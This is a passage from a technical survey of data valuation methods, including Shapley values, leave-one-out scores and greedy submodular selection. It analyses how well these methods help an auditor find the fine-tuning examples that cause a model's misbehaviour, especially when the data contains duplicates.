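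Suppose in the nine-example case that similarity is 1 within a group and 0 between groups. A copy from A then represents six examples, a copy from B two, and C one. With k = 3, greedy selection on F again takes one from each. But F measures only how many examples resemble a choice, not how much misbehaviour they cause, so facility location would still take C last even if C caused 60% of the misbehaviour and group A only 15%. In a real fine-tuning set, most of its picks would also be harmless examples, which are far more numerous. An auditor would first have to narrow the data down to suspects, or weight the sum by some estimate of harm.

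Facility location works well for choosing training data when redundancy is the main difficulty. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* tests it on synthetic data with ten classes and a budget of ten examples. Models trained on the greedy choices reached 89.5% accuracy, compared with 61.5% for the ten highest Shapley values and 60.1% for random choices. The greedy choices covered 9.7 of the ten classes on average, compared with 6.0 for the Shapley choices. With a budget of 50, the two methods were nearly equal. On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, ten greedy choices gave 77.9% accuracy. The top ten by nearest-neighbour Shapley value gave 43.3%, which was worse than random choices.

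Those comparisons change both the score and the selection method. Another test in the same work keeps the score the same and compares greedy selection, which recomputes it after each choice, with a top-k ranking, which computes it once. The score is an information measure of how much an example should reduce a model's uncertainty about its predictions on the target inputs. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, greedy selection gave 41.1% accuracy because of this recomputing, while the top-k ranking gave 21.6%, below the 28.0% for random selection.

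In *How Much Is a Dataset Worth?*, Bilmes, Bhatt and Das (2026) tested how well six functions of a training subset, all computed from last-layer gradients, could substitute for real accuracy. They trained an image classifier on many subsets of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and compared its test accuracy with each function's value. Facility location predicted accuracy best, even among subsets of equal size with equal numbers of images from every class.

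The Vendi score, another of the six, measures the diversity of a dataset, and its logarithm is submodular. Earlier work had found that it correlated well with accuracy. But when Bilmes and colleagues used greedy selection to reach higher scores than that work had, accuracy fell. So a function can track utility well on ordinary subsets but fail to do so on the subsets that maximise the function.

Greedy selection on a substitute F is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best value of F, but the guarantee extends to the utility v only if F is close to v. If F is within δ of v on every subset, the greedy set's utility is at most 1.63δ below 63% of the best utility. A high correlation between F and v on sampled subsets does not establish such a bound.

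Substitutes based on similarity can fail in several ways:

- The embedding may not register the difference that matters. In Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs, most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land. A general-purpose vision network groups the photographs mainly by background. With a budget of 20, *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* reports 21–23% accuracy on the worst-served combination of bird and background after selection for coverage, compared with 36% after random selection.
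- Bad data can attract the selection. In a CIFAR-100 pool with 30% corrupted outliers, 97% of the greedy choices were corrupted and accuracy fell to chance. Restricting the pool to its more typical half first brought accuracy to 38.7%.
- The settings matter. Bhalerao chose ten CIFAR-10 images, one per class, with 936 differently tuned submodular functions. Some of the resulting models were less accurate than models trained on random choices. Finding good settings required training models on many of the subsets, which uses up some of the saving.

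The Waterbirds failure is a concern for safety audits. In a fine-tuning set of mathematics answers where half contain mistakes, a right and a wrong answer to the same question may have almost the same embedding, and facility location would then treat them as copies. The corrupted outliers are less of a concern, because a list that is 97% corrupted would be useful to an auditor who wants to flag bad data. But those examples were easy to find because they stood out from the rest, and harmful answers that resemble ordinary ones would be harder to find.

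### Does training have diminishing returns?

The best-known evidence for diminishing returns comes from scaling laws, formulas that describe how a model's loss falls as the amount of training data grows. A typical one is

loss = c + b·d^(−β)

where d is the amount of data and b and β are positive. Each doubling of the data lowers the loss by less than the one before. Bilmes and colleagues prove that several such laws are submodular when d is the size of a set of examples. They also point out that these laws value a set by its size alone, as if all examples were interchangeable. In their own experiments, some training sets with 5% of ImageNet gave better accuracy than others with 20%. Scaling laws therefore support diminishing returns on average, which leaves room for increasing returns among particular examples.

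*When Do Score-Based Data Valuation Methods Work, and Why?* gives a simple learner with increasing returns. The learner labels numbers between 0 and 1, where the correct label is 1 above one half and 0 below. It puts its threshold midway between the largest training number below one half and the smallest above it. If all its training numbers are on one side of one half, it gives every number that side's label. With no data, it labels every number 0.

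The learner's accuracy is one half when it is trained on no data, on 0.49 alone, or on 0.51 alone. When it is trained on both points, its threshold is exactly 0.50 and it makes no mistakes. Adding 0.51 to the empty set therefore leaves accuracy unchanged, while adding it to {0.49} raises accuracy from one half to 1.

The submodularity defect is the largest amount by which an example's contribution to a set exceeds its contribution to a subset of that set. A submodular utility has a defect of zero. Patel and colleagues give the midpoint learner a defect of 1/4, but their proof omits the case where the subset is empty, and the example above shows that the defect is 1/2. They also treat the learner as monotone, but it isn't. Adding 0.49 to {0.40, 0.60} moves the threshold from 0.50 to 0.545 and lowers accuracy from 100% to 95.5%.

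For a monotone utility, a defect of ε lowers the greedy guarantee by at most kε, because each of the k steps in the proof can lose up to ε. If the utility cannot exceed 1 and k is 100, a defect of 0.01 makes the guarantee vacuous.

Bilmes and colleagues use a condition based on ratios instead. Each example must add at least ζ times as much to the smaller set as it adds to the larger one. Greedy selection then reaches at least 1 − e^(−ζ) of the best possible value, which is 39% when ζ = 0.5. For the midpoint learner ζ is zero, so this guarantee fails too.

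Greedy selection can succeed even without a guarantee. With k = 2 and plenty of training numbers to choose from, it picks the first number at random, then looks for a second that is about as far from 1/2 on the other side. The resulting learner is almost perfect.

### Groups that need several members

Greedy selection does worse when an effect requires several similar examples. Patel and colleagues modify the coverage function so that a group counts only once the selected set contains r of its members. When r is at least 2, the first r − 1 members add nothing, the rth adds the group's whole effect, and any further members add nothing.

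Suppose that in the nine-example case a group needs two copies to cause any misbehaviour, and that the fine-tuning set also contains 1,000 harmless examples. At the first step, every example adds zero utility, so greedy selection picks at random. With k = 3, it finds a working pair only if one of its first two picks comes from A or B, which has a probability of about 1.6%. Otherwise it ends with a utility of zero, although any two copies from A would give 0.60. Measuring every pair would find the working pairs, but would take about 509,000 training runs.

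Fine-tuning a language model on a single answer may produce no measurable misbehaviour, whichever answer it is. Greedy selection would then base its first choice on noise.

Patel and colleagues prove a limit that applies to all selection methods, greedy or not, when groups need different numbers of members and those numbers are unknown. Their construction has k groups, each independently "good" with probability 1/r₀. A good group needs r₀ members to count. The others need more than k, so no selection within the budget can complete them. The utility is the share of groups that the selection completes.

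When k = 100 and r₀ = 10, a method has to use ten examples on a group to find out whether it is good, so it can test at most ten groups. On average, one of these is good. Someone who knew the good groups in advance would complete almost nine on average. In general, the proof shows that no method's expected utility exceeds 4/r₀ of the expected best, as long as r₀ is at most about k/5.5. Since r₀ can grow with k, no method can achieve a constant fraction of the expected best for all k.

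This result is weaker for audits than it sounds, because the proof assumes that a method learns about a group only by putting its members into the final selection. An auditor who can retrain on any subset and knows which examples belong together can train on ten members of each group in turn. After 100 runs, the auditor would know all the good groups without using any of the budget, and could then complete as many of them as the budget allows. The theorem still limits methods that measure only what they have already chosen, and it gives other auditors a reason to test whole groups.

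### Adding to a large core

Patel and colleagues partly defend diminishing returns. Jumps like the midpoint learner's occur when the training set lacks something essential, such as any example from one side of the boundary. In many applications, however, people add a few examples to a large dataset that already covers the essentials, so Patel and colleagues measure the defect only over sets that contain a fixed core.

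For the midpoint learner, Patel and colleagues prove that a core of m random numbers (with m at least 4) has an expected defect of at most 4/m. When the core has many numbers, there is almost certainly one on each side of one half, and the gap between the closest number on each side is less than 2/(m + 1) on average. The threshold lies inside that gap, so a further example can move it only slightly. In this proof, too, they assume that adding data never hurts, but the bound is loose enough to hold without that assumption.

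In the abstract of a March 2026 talk, Patel states the result for the broader class of uniformly stable learning algorithms, whose predictions change little when one training example changes. This is plausible because two tiny contributions cannot differ by much.

For the same reason, the result supports greedy selection less than it appears to. As the core grows, the possible gains shrink along with the defect. A midpoint learner with a core of m numbers has an expected error of at most about 1/m left to correct. The penalty in the greedy guarantee is k times a bound of 4/m, which is more than the total possible gain. A useful result would have to show that the defect becomes small relative to the remaining contributions.

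Patel and colleagues also measured violations of diminishing returns in two real tasks: logistic regression on a9a, a benchmark dataset, and a small neural network that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 5s in MNIST. They drew several random pools of n examples. From each pool, they sampled many combinations of a set, a smaller set inside it and one further example, and recorded the largest violation in test accuracy. In both tasks, the average of these largest violations fell clearly as n grew.

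The experiment does not quite test the claim about cores. The theory concerns sets that contain the core, but the experiment samples sets from inside the pool, and the smaller set could have as few as one example even when the pool is large. Adding examples to a pool cannot reduce the largest violation over all possible combinations, because every old combination is still available. The experiment found a drop only in the largest violation among randomly sampled sets, which tend to be bigger when the pool is bigger. The measurements suggest that strong complementarity is rare among large random training sets, but an auditor is looking for particular examples that may be rare or unusual.

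An auditor could apply the idea by adding suspect examples to a core of ordinary fine-tuning data and measuring the change in misbehaviour. This avoids training on a single example, but the core must not already contain the cause. If one copy from group A were in the core, the other five would add nothing, and greedy selection would choose one copy each from B and C and miss A, the group responsible for most of the misbehaviour.

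### Greedy selection against one-round methods

Greedy selection uses each result to choose what to measure next. A one-round method fixes all the subsets it will measure in advance, then computes its selection from the results by any rule. Leave-one-out values and Shapley values estimated from random orders chosen beforehand are both one-round methods. Patel and colleagues show that every one-round selection can be written as a ranking, since a method can give high scores to the examples it selects. A better scoring formula therefore cannot overcome a limit on one-round methods.

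They prove such a limit for a utility that is neither monotone nor submodular. The dataset has k layers of k examples each, with one correct example in each layer. A selection passes a layer if it contains the correct example and no other from that layer. The utility is the number of consecutive layers the selection passes, starting from the first.

Greedy selection solves this perfectly. At the first step, only the correct example of layer 1 raises the utility. At the second step, only the correct example of layer 2 does, and after k steps the selected set has a utility of k. This takes at most nk measurements. For any k of 6 or more, a one-round method with the same number of measurements has an expected utility of at most 6, even when k = 100 and greedy selection reaches 100.

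A subset chosen in advance passes the first t layers with probability at most 1/k^t. With k³ measurements, at most one subset on average passes three layers, and probably none passes a fourth. The results give no information about the deeper layers, so the method's choices there are guesses.

This utility is ideally suited to greedy selection, because it always indicates which example to take next. A single wrong example also cancels everything after its layer, and no one has shown that training data behaves like that. Greedy selection can itself fail when a utility is not monotone. If that utility is non-negative and submodular, the best-known remedy is to choose at random among the k most promising examples at each step, which guarantees 1/e, or about 37%, of the best possible utility on average.

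For monotone submodular utilities, Patel and colleagues show that Shapley and leave-one-out rankings can do far worse than greedy selection because of duplicates. They leave open whether every one-round method can do this badly in realistic learning problems. Earlier researchers proved a gap for general submodular functions, but only using artificial constructions. They also developed algorithms that nearly match the greedy guarantee in a number of rounds that grows only with the logarithm of n. An auditor with many processors could use one of these to choose a large set without waiting for k successive rounds of retraining.

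## How duplicates share credit and mislead a top-k ranking

When several training examples are copies of one another, the Shapley value divides the credit for their joint effect equally among them. If a cause of misbehaviour appears many times in the data, each copy therefore has a low value, and a top-k ranking can omit them all while including examples of rarer causes that matter less.

### Why each of m copies gets 1/m

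Take a group of m copies that causes a share w of the misbehaviour. Any one copy is enough to cause all of it, and the group does not interact with the rest of the data. When an auditor adds the examples in a random order, the first copy to arrive raises the utility by w and the later ones add nothing. Each copy has the same chance of coming first, 1/m, so its Shapley value is

φ = w/m

For the nine-example case, this gives:

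| Group | Number of examples | Share of misbehaviour | Shapley value of each | Leave-one-out value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 copies | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 |
| B | 2 copies | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |
| C | 1 example | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The Shapley values rank the groups in reverse order of importance. With k = 3, the ranking selects C and both copies from B, which have a combined utility of 0.40. Greedy selection picks one example from each group and reaches 1.00. Even three examples picked at random have an average utility of 0.79, because they almost always include a copy from A. The ranking reaches 1.00 only at k = 4, when it adds the first copy from A.

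This is a failure for an auditor who wants to read examples of every cause. But C and the two copies from B are the best three examples to delete, since deleting them removes 0.40 of the misbehaviour and no other three would remove more.

Every copy of A and B has a leave-one-out value of zero because deleting it leaves another copy in place. A top-three list by leave-one-out value therefore consists of C and two copies picked at random from the eight tied at zero. Its average utility is 0.84, higher than the Shapley list's, but only by luck, because the scores contain no information about whether A or B matters more.

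Changing the weights on subset sizes does not solve the problem. A copy's Banzhaf value falls even faster than its Shapley value as the group grows, because the copy adds value only when a random subset contains none of the other m − 1 copies. Its value is therefore w/2^(m−1), or about 0.019 for each copy in A. A score that puts all its weight on the empty set instead gives each copy in A the full 0.60, and the top three are then all from A.

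The underlying difficulty is the symmetry axiom. Any symmetric score gives all copies in a group the same number, so a ranking works through one group completely before it starts on the next. In the nine-example case, the best such order is B, then A, which reaches 0.85 with three examples. A symmetric score can get to 1.00 only if it happens to give different groups the same number and the random tie-break is lucky. (Splitting also creates an incentive in data markets: a seller who holds one of m identical records can raise their share from 1/m to 2/(m + 1) by submitting it twice.)

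### The duplicate-group theorem

*When Do Score-Based Data Valuation Methods Work, and Why?* proves a general version of this. Even when utility is monotone and submodular, the k examples with the highest exact Shapley values can have as little as roughly 1/k of the best possible utility. Greedy selection is guaranteed at least 63% of it under the same conditions.

The construction uses k + 1 groups of k copies each. One group, the decoy, is worth M. The other k groups are worth slightly less, (1 − ε)M each, where ε is a small positive number. Every copy in the decoy group has a Shapley value of M/k and every other example has (1 − ε)M/k. The k copies in the decoy group therefore take all k places on the list, and their joint utility is M. The best set takes one copy from the decoy group and one from each of k − 1 others, for a utility of

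M + (k − 1)(1 − ε)M

With k = 10, ε = 0.01 and M = 1, there are 110 examples in 11 groups. The ranked list has a value of 1, and the best list has a value of 1 + 9 × 0.99 = 9.91. If the groups together account for all the misbehaviour, the ranked list represents about 9% of it and the best list about 91%.

Like the nine-example case, this utility matches a nearest-neighbour learner, so it is not purely artificial. But the result depends on very precise Shapley values. The decoy copies are worth 0.1 each and the others 0.099, and estimation errors would usually be larger than that difference. With enough noise, the list becomes close to a random choice of ten examples, which has an average utility of about 6.9, much higher than that of the list chosen using exact values.

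Larger differences in group size cause clearer failures. Suppose one group of 9,000 copies causes 90% of the misbehaviour, and 100 unique examples cause 0.1% each. Each copy has a value of 0.0001 and each unique example 0.001. The top ten are all unique examples and represent 1% of the misbehaviour, while one copy and nine unique examples would represent 90.9%. The ratio is about 1/90, far below the theorem's 1/k. This case is also closer to what an auditor might find, since a harmful pattern that a data generator repeats thousands of times may well be the main cause of a behaviour.

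Splitting credit among copies can also help. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* considers nine unique examples and one group of 91 copies, with all ten causes equally important. The Shapley value ranks the unique examples first because each copy gets only 1/91 of what a unique example gets. With k = 9, the list therefore represents nine causes, the most possible, while nine random examples would represent fewer than two on average. Dividing credit thus roughly corrects for redundancy, but it misleads when the large groups are also the important ones or when the list reaches a group and fills up with its copies.

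The theorem in *When Do Score-Based Data Valuation Methods Work, and Why?* needs a different construction for leave-one-out. Every group has at least two members, so all the values are zero and the top k are a random choice. Most examples belong to groups that add little utility. For k = 10 there are 101,010 examples, of which 1,010 belong to 11 groups worth 1 each and the rest to 1,000 groups worth 0.01 each. Ten random examples have an average utility of about 0.2, while the best ten have a utility of 10.

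### What a tie between groups costs

If all groups have the same size and worth, their Shapley values tie and there is no decoy. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* works out what a top-k ranking loses in this milder situation. With r groups of m copies each, the list is a random set of k examples, and the expected number of groups it represents is

r · [1 − C((r − 1)m, k) / C(rm, k)]

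The fraction is the chance that none of the k examples comes from a given group. In a large dataset, the formula is close to r · [1 − (1 − 1/r)^k]. Greedy selection picks examples from k groups, or from all r groups if k is larger than r.

With ten large groups, two random examples cover 1.9 groups on average, ten cover 6.5, and 30 cover 9.6. The loss is therefore small when the budget is much smaller or much larger than the number of groups, and largest when the two are about equal. If there are many groups and the budget equals their number, the list misses about 1/e of them, or 37%.

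Small differences between copies do not improve on this. If each example's score is a group value plus independent noise, and the groups are the same size, then the top k covers, on average, no more groups than k examples chosen at random. It covers fewer if the group values differ.

In *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, the photographs with the highest nearest-neighbour Shapley values came from fewer classes than randomly chosen ones. The top ten CIFAR-10 images covered 5.3 of the ten classes on average, compared with 6.3 for ten random images. On CIFAR-100, the top 100 images covered 60 classes, and 100 random images covered 64. These are averages over only three runs, and images of the same class are far from being copies, but the difference is in the direction the theory predicts for a score that tends to be higher for some groups.

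### Sampling in proportion to Shapley values

Since the decoy group wins by a tiny margin, an auditor might draw examples at random, with probabilities proportional to their Shapley values, instead of taking the top k. *When Do Score-Based Data Valuation Methods Work, and Why?* proves that this can also yield a utility of order 1/k of the best.

The values of the copies in a group add up to the group's worth, so drawing examples in proportion to their values also draws groups in proportion to their worth. This method fails when many unimportant groups together hold most of the credit. Suppose k = 10, and there are ten groups worth 1 each and 10,000 groups worth 0.01 each. The important groups hold 10 of the total credit of 110, so each draw has a one in eleven chance of picking one. On average, ten draws include fewer than one important group and have a utility of about 1, while the best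 possible utility is 10.

Recomputing the Shapley values after each draw does not help much. Once the list contains one copy from a group, the other copies add nothing and their values drop to zero, so the auditor stops drawing duplicates. But the 10,000 small groups still hold most of the remaining credit, and the expected utility is still about 1. The same paper proves similar limits for drawing without replacement from the original values and for drawing a whole set of k examples in proportion to its total value. The second method is equivalent to drawing one example in proportion to its value and the other k − 1 uniformly at random.

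Another option is to recompute the values before each pick and take the highest. In the nine-example case, this picks C, then a copy from B, then one from A, reaching 1.00 with three examples. It still starts with the least important cause, because the copies in A share their credit until one of them is on the list. In the case with 9,000 copies, the method takes ten unique examples and never gets to the main cause. Greedy selection avoids this because it measures what an example adds to the current list, without averaging over orders in which another copy comes first.

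### Different utilities with the same Shapley values

The failures described so far concern particular ways of using Shapley values. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* examines whether any other way of using them would do better. It considers someone who knows the Shapley value of every example and has to decide which of two sets, S₁ or S₂, has the higher utility.

The paper illustrates the problem with three clients, organisations that each hold some training data. The test set consists of equal parts from three sources. In one situation, each client holds data from a different source. In the other, clients 1 and 2 both hold data from the first two sources, and client 3 holds data from the third. The utility is the share of the test set that the model handles correctly:

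| Clients whose data is used | Utility if each has a different source | Utility if 1 and 2 have the same data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 and 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 and 3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 |

Every client has a Shapley value of 1/3 in both situations. In the second, clients 1 and 2 split the 2/3 that either could provide alone. Someone who can choose only two clients should avoid the pair 1 and 2 in that situation, but can't tell this from the values. Always choosing 1 and 3 wouldn't be safe either, because if those two had the same data, all three values would again be 1/3 and the right choice would include client 2.

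The general proof uses a game in which every example's Shapley value is zero. For a group T of at least two examples, a set has utility 1 if it contains exactly one member of T and 0 otherwise. When examples are added in random order, the first member of T adds 1 to the utility, the second subtracts 1, and every other example adds 0. Each member of T is as likely to be first as second, so its average contribution is zero. Adding any multiple of this game to a utility therefore changes the utilities of many sets without changing any Shapley value. The two columns of the table differ by one third of this game, with T consisting of clients 1 and 2.

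With three or more examples, there is always a T that shifts the utility of S₁ relative to S₂, and a large enough multiple of that shift reverses their order. So for any list of Shapley values, S₁ is at least as good as S₂ under one utility with those values, and S₂ is better under another.

Therefore, no rule that uses only the values can beat guessing in the worst case. Let a be such a rule's lowest probability of answering correctly over all utilities where S₁ is at least as good as S₂, and b its lowest over all utilities where S₂ is better. Then a + b is at most 1, which a coin toss achieves. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* extends the result to leave-one-out and Banzhaf values.

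### Is any utility possible?

The theorem allows a subset to have any number as its utility, including negative and very large numbers. The paper states that utilities lie between 0 and 1, but its proof ignores this limit. Within that limit, some lists of Shapley values do determine the utility. If one example has a Shapley value of 1, all its marginal contributions must be 1, since none can be larger. The utility must then be 1 for every set that contains the example and 0 for every other set.

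In *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) object more broadly that utilities in machine learning are not arbitrary, because they always come from a particular model trained on particular data. A negative result about all possible utilities need not apply to these utilities, and Shapley values have selected good data in several experiments.

This is a fair objection to the general theorem. A rule could be right on almost every real dataset and still have a + b = 0, because the theorem is only about its worst cases. But the objection does not apply to the three-client table, whose two utilities lie between 0 and 1, are monotone and submodular, and describe ordinary training data. Even if the theorem were restricted to realistic utilities, the ambiguity between duplicates and independent examples would remain.

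Tian and colleagues similarly found that when they trained models on different subsets of the data, subsets with the same sum of Shapley values produced models with a range of accuracies. They explain that examples with equal values can be useful for different test cases, and that a sum ignores whether the set already handles those cases. They report that top-k lists therefore fill up with duplicates or with data from a single class. Their method, NASH, keeps a separate value for each test case.

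The theorem also assumes that the auditor knows only the Shapley values. In practice, an auditor who estimates them by sampling has already measured the utilities of many subsets, and can usually compare the texts of the top examples to find similar ones. The three-client problem is resolved once the auditor notices that two clients hold the same data.

### When the copies are not exact

Real datasets contain paraphrases, shared templates and texts that differ by a few words. A top-k list should account for how much a second member of such a group adds when the first is already present.

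Suppose in the nine-example case that half of each group's effect needs only one member, and the other half grows in proportion to the number of members. One example from A then has a utility of 0.35, one from B about 0.19, and C 0.15, so the best three examples together have a utility of 0.69 instead of 1.00. The Shapley values are the same as before, because the members of a group still contribute equally and share its full worth. The top three are again C and both Bs, with a combined utility of 0.40. If the whole effect grew in proportion to the number of members, the utility would be additive, and those three would be the best possible choice. The same nine Shapley values can therefore lead to a poor selection, a mediocre one or the best one, depending on how far the examples can replace each other.

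*When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* shows the same transition in an experiment on synthetic data. The data start in ten tight groups, and gradually adding noise makes the members of each group less alike. With a budget of ten examples, the experiment compares greedy selection with the top ten by leverage, a measure of how unusual an example's features are. Greedy selection's accuracy was 35 percentage points higher at the lowest noise level and 30 points higher at the next. The gap then fell to 3.5 points and disappeared at higher noise levels. Leverage is not a Shapley value, but the experiment isolates how redundancy affects a one-time ranking.

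A second copy of a passage still adds to its effect on a language model. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) inserted 100 artificial passages into 100 books and fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion parameters on them. They tested how well the model's predictions distinguished these passages from similar ones that were not in the training data, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The result was 0.59 when each passage appeared once and 0.90 when it appeared ten times. Ten versions that differed from the original in four of about 100 tokens gave 0.87. Even with 32 tokens replaced, the result was 0.68.

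So near-copies reinforced each other, and the first one contributed only a small part of the memorisation. Memorising a passage is different from adopting a behaviour, and these figures are not Shapley utilities. But if the effects of harmful answers accumulate in the same way, the assumption that one copy is enough is too strong for fine-tuning, and a list with several copies of the same answer is less wasteful than the duplicate-group theorem implies. The copies would still be redundant for a person reading them.

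Symmetry also guarantees equal Shapley values only for exact copies, so chance can decide the order of near-copies. *SCARV* (2026) trained text classifiers repeatedly with different random seeds and ranked the training examples by loss each time. The rank correlation between two seeds averaged 0.60 on a sentiment dataset with added near-duplicates and 0.33 on a dataset of sentence pairs. Taking each example's median score over five runs raised these figures to 0.84 and 0.63. Gradient-based scores were much more stable, with correlations of 0.88 or higher before any averaging. None of these scores were Shapley values, but Shapley estimates that rely on retraining have the same source of noise. Averaging makes a ranking more reproducible, but it also brings near-copies closer to a tie and doesn't stop them from appearing together.

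### Redundant input features

Shapley values have also long been used to score a model's input features, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, and redundancy causes trouble there too. *MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) considers a chain of three features in which the second is the first plus random noise, the third is the second plus noise, and the outcome is the third plus noise. The first two features add nothing to a prediction that already uses the third. The utility is the amount of variation in the outcome that a set of features explains, and the Shapley values are 2/6, 5/6 and 11/6. The first two values are positive because each of those features adds to the utility in some orders where it comes before the third.

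To fix this, *MinShap* replaces a feature's average contribution over all orders with its minimum contribution. The scores for the three features become 0, 0 and 1, so only the third remains. For this to work in general, a feature that adds nothing to some set must also add nothing to any larger set, a condition that Zheng and Raskutti call null monotonicity. The minimum is then zero exactly when the feature is redundant given all the others.

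This remedy would make the problem worse if applied to training examples. The smallest contribution of every copy in A and B is zero, so only C would keep a positive score, just as with leave-one-out. Two identical features would also score zero, even if the model needs one of them. Null monotonicity also excludes complementary examples such as r in the three-example case, which adds nothing until p is present. *MinShap* is meant to discard features whose information is available elsewhere, but an auditor needs to keep one example from each duplicate group.

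## Conditions under which a top-k ranking works

A top-k ranking fails in the nine-example case because an example's usefulness depends on what the list already contains. A copy from group A adds more than C to an empty list, but less than C to a list that already has a copy from A. If the examples keep the same order of usefulness whatever the list contains, a single ranking is enough to find the best set.

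### Additive utilities

This holds most clearly for an additive utility, in which each example i contributes a fixed amount w(i) to every set:

v(S) = Σ over i in S of w(i)

When the utility is additive, each example i adds a fixed amount w(i) to any set it joins. Any weighted average of its marginal contributions therefore also equals w(i), including its Shapley, Banzhaf and leave-one-out values. The k examples with the highest values make the k largest contributions, so no other set of k examples has a higher utility. *Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that Shapley, Beta Shapley and Banzhaf rankings are therefore optimal at every list length. Deleting the top k examples also lowers the utility at least as much as deleting any other k, because the loss is the sum of the deleted examples' contributions.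 An auditor who knew that the utility was additive would not need Shapley values, since leave-one-out values give the same ranking after n + 1 training runs.

A misbehaviour rate cannot exceed 1, so the effects of training examples on it cannot be additive without limit. If each of 1,000 harmful answers raises the rate by 0.01 on its own, those increases sum to 10, and the joint effect must be smaller than that sum.

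### Monotone transforms of additive utilities

An effect that levels off can still suit a ranking. Suppose the utility has the form

v(S) = f(w₀ + Σ over i in S of w(i))

where w₀ is a constant and f is any function that never decreases. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* proves that the k highest Shapley values then form the best set for every k.

If w(i) ≥ w(j), adding example i to any set that contains neither i nor j gives at least as high a utility as adding j. The difference φ(i) − φ(j) is a positively weighted sum of these utility differences, so φ(i) ≥ φ(j). The Shapley values therefore follow the order of the w(i), and the k examples with the largest w(i) have the highest total. If two examples have the same Shapley value, either can replace the other in any set without changing the utility.

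For example, let three examples have w = 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and let the misbehaviour rate equal their sum up to a ceiling of 0.6. Their Shapley values are 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15, which is the right order. Any two of the examples reach the ceiling without the third, so their leave-one-out values are all zero and a leave-one-out ranking would order them at random.

A kernel classifier has a utility of this kind when there is only one test case. Each training example i has a label y(i) of +1 or −1, and the kernel K(i, t) measures its similarity to the test case t. The classifier adds up y(i) · K(i, t) over the training set and predicts the sign of the total. Let the utility be 1 if the prediction matches the correct label y(t) and 0 if not, and define

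w(i) = y(i) · y(t) · K(i, t)

The prediction is correct when the sum of the w(i) is positive, so the utility is a step function of an additive function. A training example similar to t has a w(i) of large magnitude, positive if its label matches t's correct label and negative otherwise.

The result does not extend to an average over many test cases, because each case has its own w(i). In the nine-example setup, the utility for a prompt that depends on group A is a step function of the number of copies from A, and the same goes for B and C. But no single set of weights fits the average, because whether C or a copy from A adds more depends on what the list already contains. Tian and colleagues point out that the condition requires the examples' contributions to have the same ranking in every subset.

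### When every harmful example outranks every harmless one

The search for harmful examples needs less than this. It requires a fixed order between the harmful and the harmless examples, while the order within each group may change. Suppose that exactly k examples are harmful, and that for every harmful example h, every harmless example g and every set S containing neither,

v(S ∪ {h}) ≥ v(S ∪ {g})

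where v is the misbehaviour rate. Then the k highest Shapley values belong to the harmful examples (apart from ties that make no difference), and no other set of k examples has a higher utility. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* proves this for accuracy, with correctly labelled examples at the top and mislabelled ones at the bottom. The proof starts from any set of k examples and replaces the wrong ones with right ones, one at a time. No replacement lowers the utility, and the process ends at the set the ranking selects.

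This condition still holds when there are duplicates. In the nine-example case, a copy from A adds either 0.60 or nothing, and a harmless example always adds nothing. All nine harmful examples have Shapley values between 0.10 and 0.15 and every other example has zero, so the top nine are exactly the harmful examples. Sharing credit lowers each copy's value, but not to zero. Leave-one-out would find only C, because the copies in A and B score zero, as the harmless examples do. In a very large group, though, the exact values may be positive but too small to estimate.

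The guarantee applies only when k equals the number of harmful examples. A shorter list would still contain only harmful examples, but they might all be copies of one another. This would be a problem for an auditor reading the examples, but not if the list is only used to flag them.

*Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* describes the condition as generally true of mislabelled data under any reasonable learning algorithm, citing Kwon and Zou's comparison of contributions. That comparison supports the condition only on average, since the two groups' confidence bands overlapped in large subsets. But flagging only requires the condition to hold on average, because the Shapley value is itself an average. Tian and colleagues explain that wrong labels fit the condition well because a corrupted example tends to hurt predictions on all test cases, and so has a low value for every one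 of them.

"Harmful" in this condition refers to an example's effect on the measured behaviour. An offensive answer that has no effect on the model's behaviour on the test prompts can rank below an innocent-looking answer that strengthens the misbehaviour. The ranking will then differ from that of a person who judges examples by their text.

A ranking also does not show where the harmful examples end. When the utility is accuracy, an example with a negative value lowers accuracy on average, but deleting only the examples below zero can leave harmful ones in the data. *On the Inflation of KNN-Shapley Value* (Yang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) tested this cut-off on 10,000 texts from SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. The nearest-neighbour Shapley values of 1,452 examples were below zero. Deleting those raised the classifier's accuracy from 72.7% to 81.6%,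 and deleting another 4,548 examples with positive values raised it to 89.8%.

Yang and colleagues attribute the inflated values to very small subsets, where an example can receive credit for test cases it would never affect in the full dataset. Leaving out small subsets brought the right cut-off closer to zero on all nine datasets they tried. Their results show that this classifier did better without 6,000 of the sentences, but not that those sentences had wrong labels.

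### Experiments with flipped labels

If rankings are good at separating bad data from good, they should work better on datasets with more bad data. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* tests this with logistic regression, a simple classifier, on several public datasets. Each training set had 200 examples, with a random share of the labels wrong. The experimenters estimated the Shapley values from 40,000 utility measurements, equivalent to 200 random orders. For comparison, they drew 50,000 random subsets of each size and recorded the average and highest accuracy.

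On data without flipped labels, the top-k selection was slightly better than the average random subset at some sizes and worse at others, and it was far worse than the best random subset. With many labels flipped, it came close to the best random subset or beat it. A small neural network gave similar results.

The experimenters measured accuracy on the same 2,000 examples they had used to compute the Shapley values. This favours the Shapley selection, yet it still gained little on clean data. Some of its improvement on noisy data arises because the random subset it is compared with contains many wrong labels. The results are good evidence that a Shapley ranking leaves out bad examples, but they give little reason to trust its choice among good ones.

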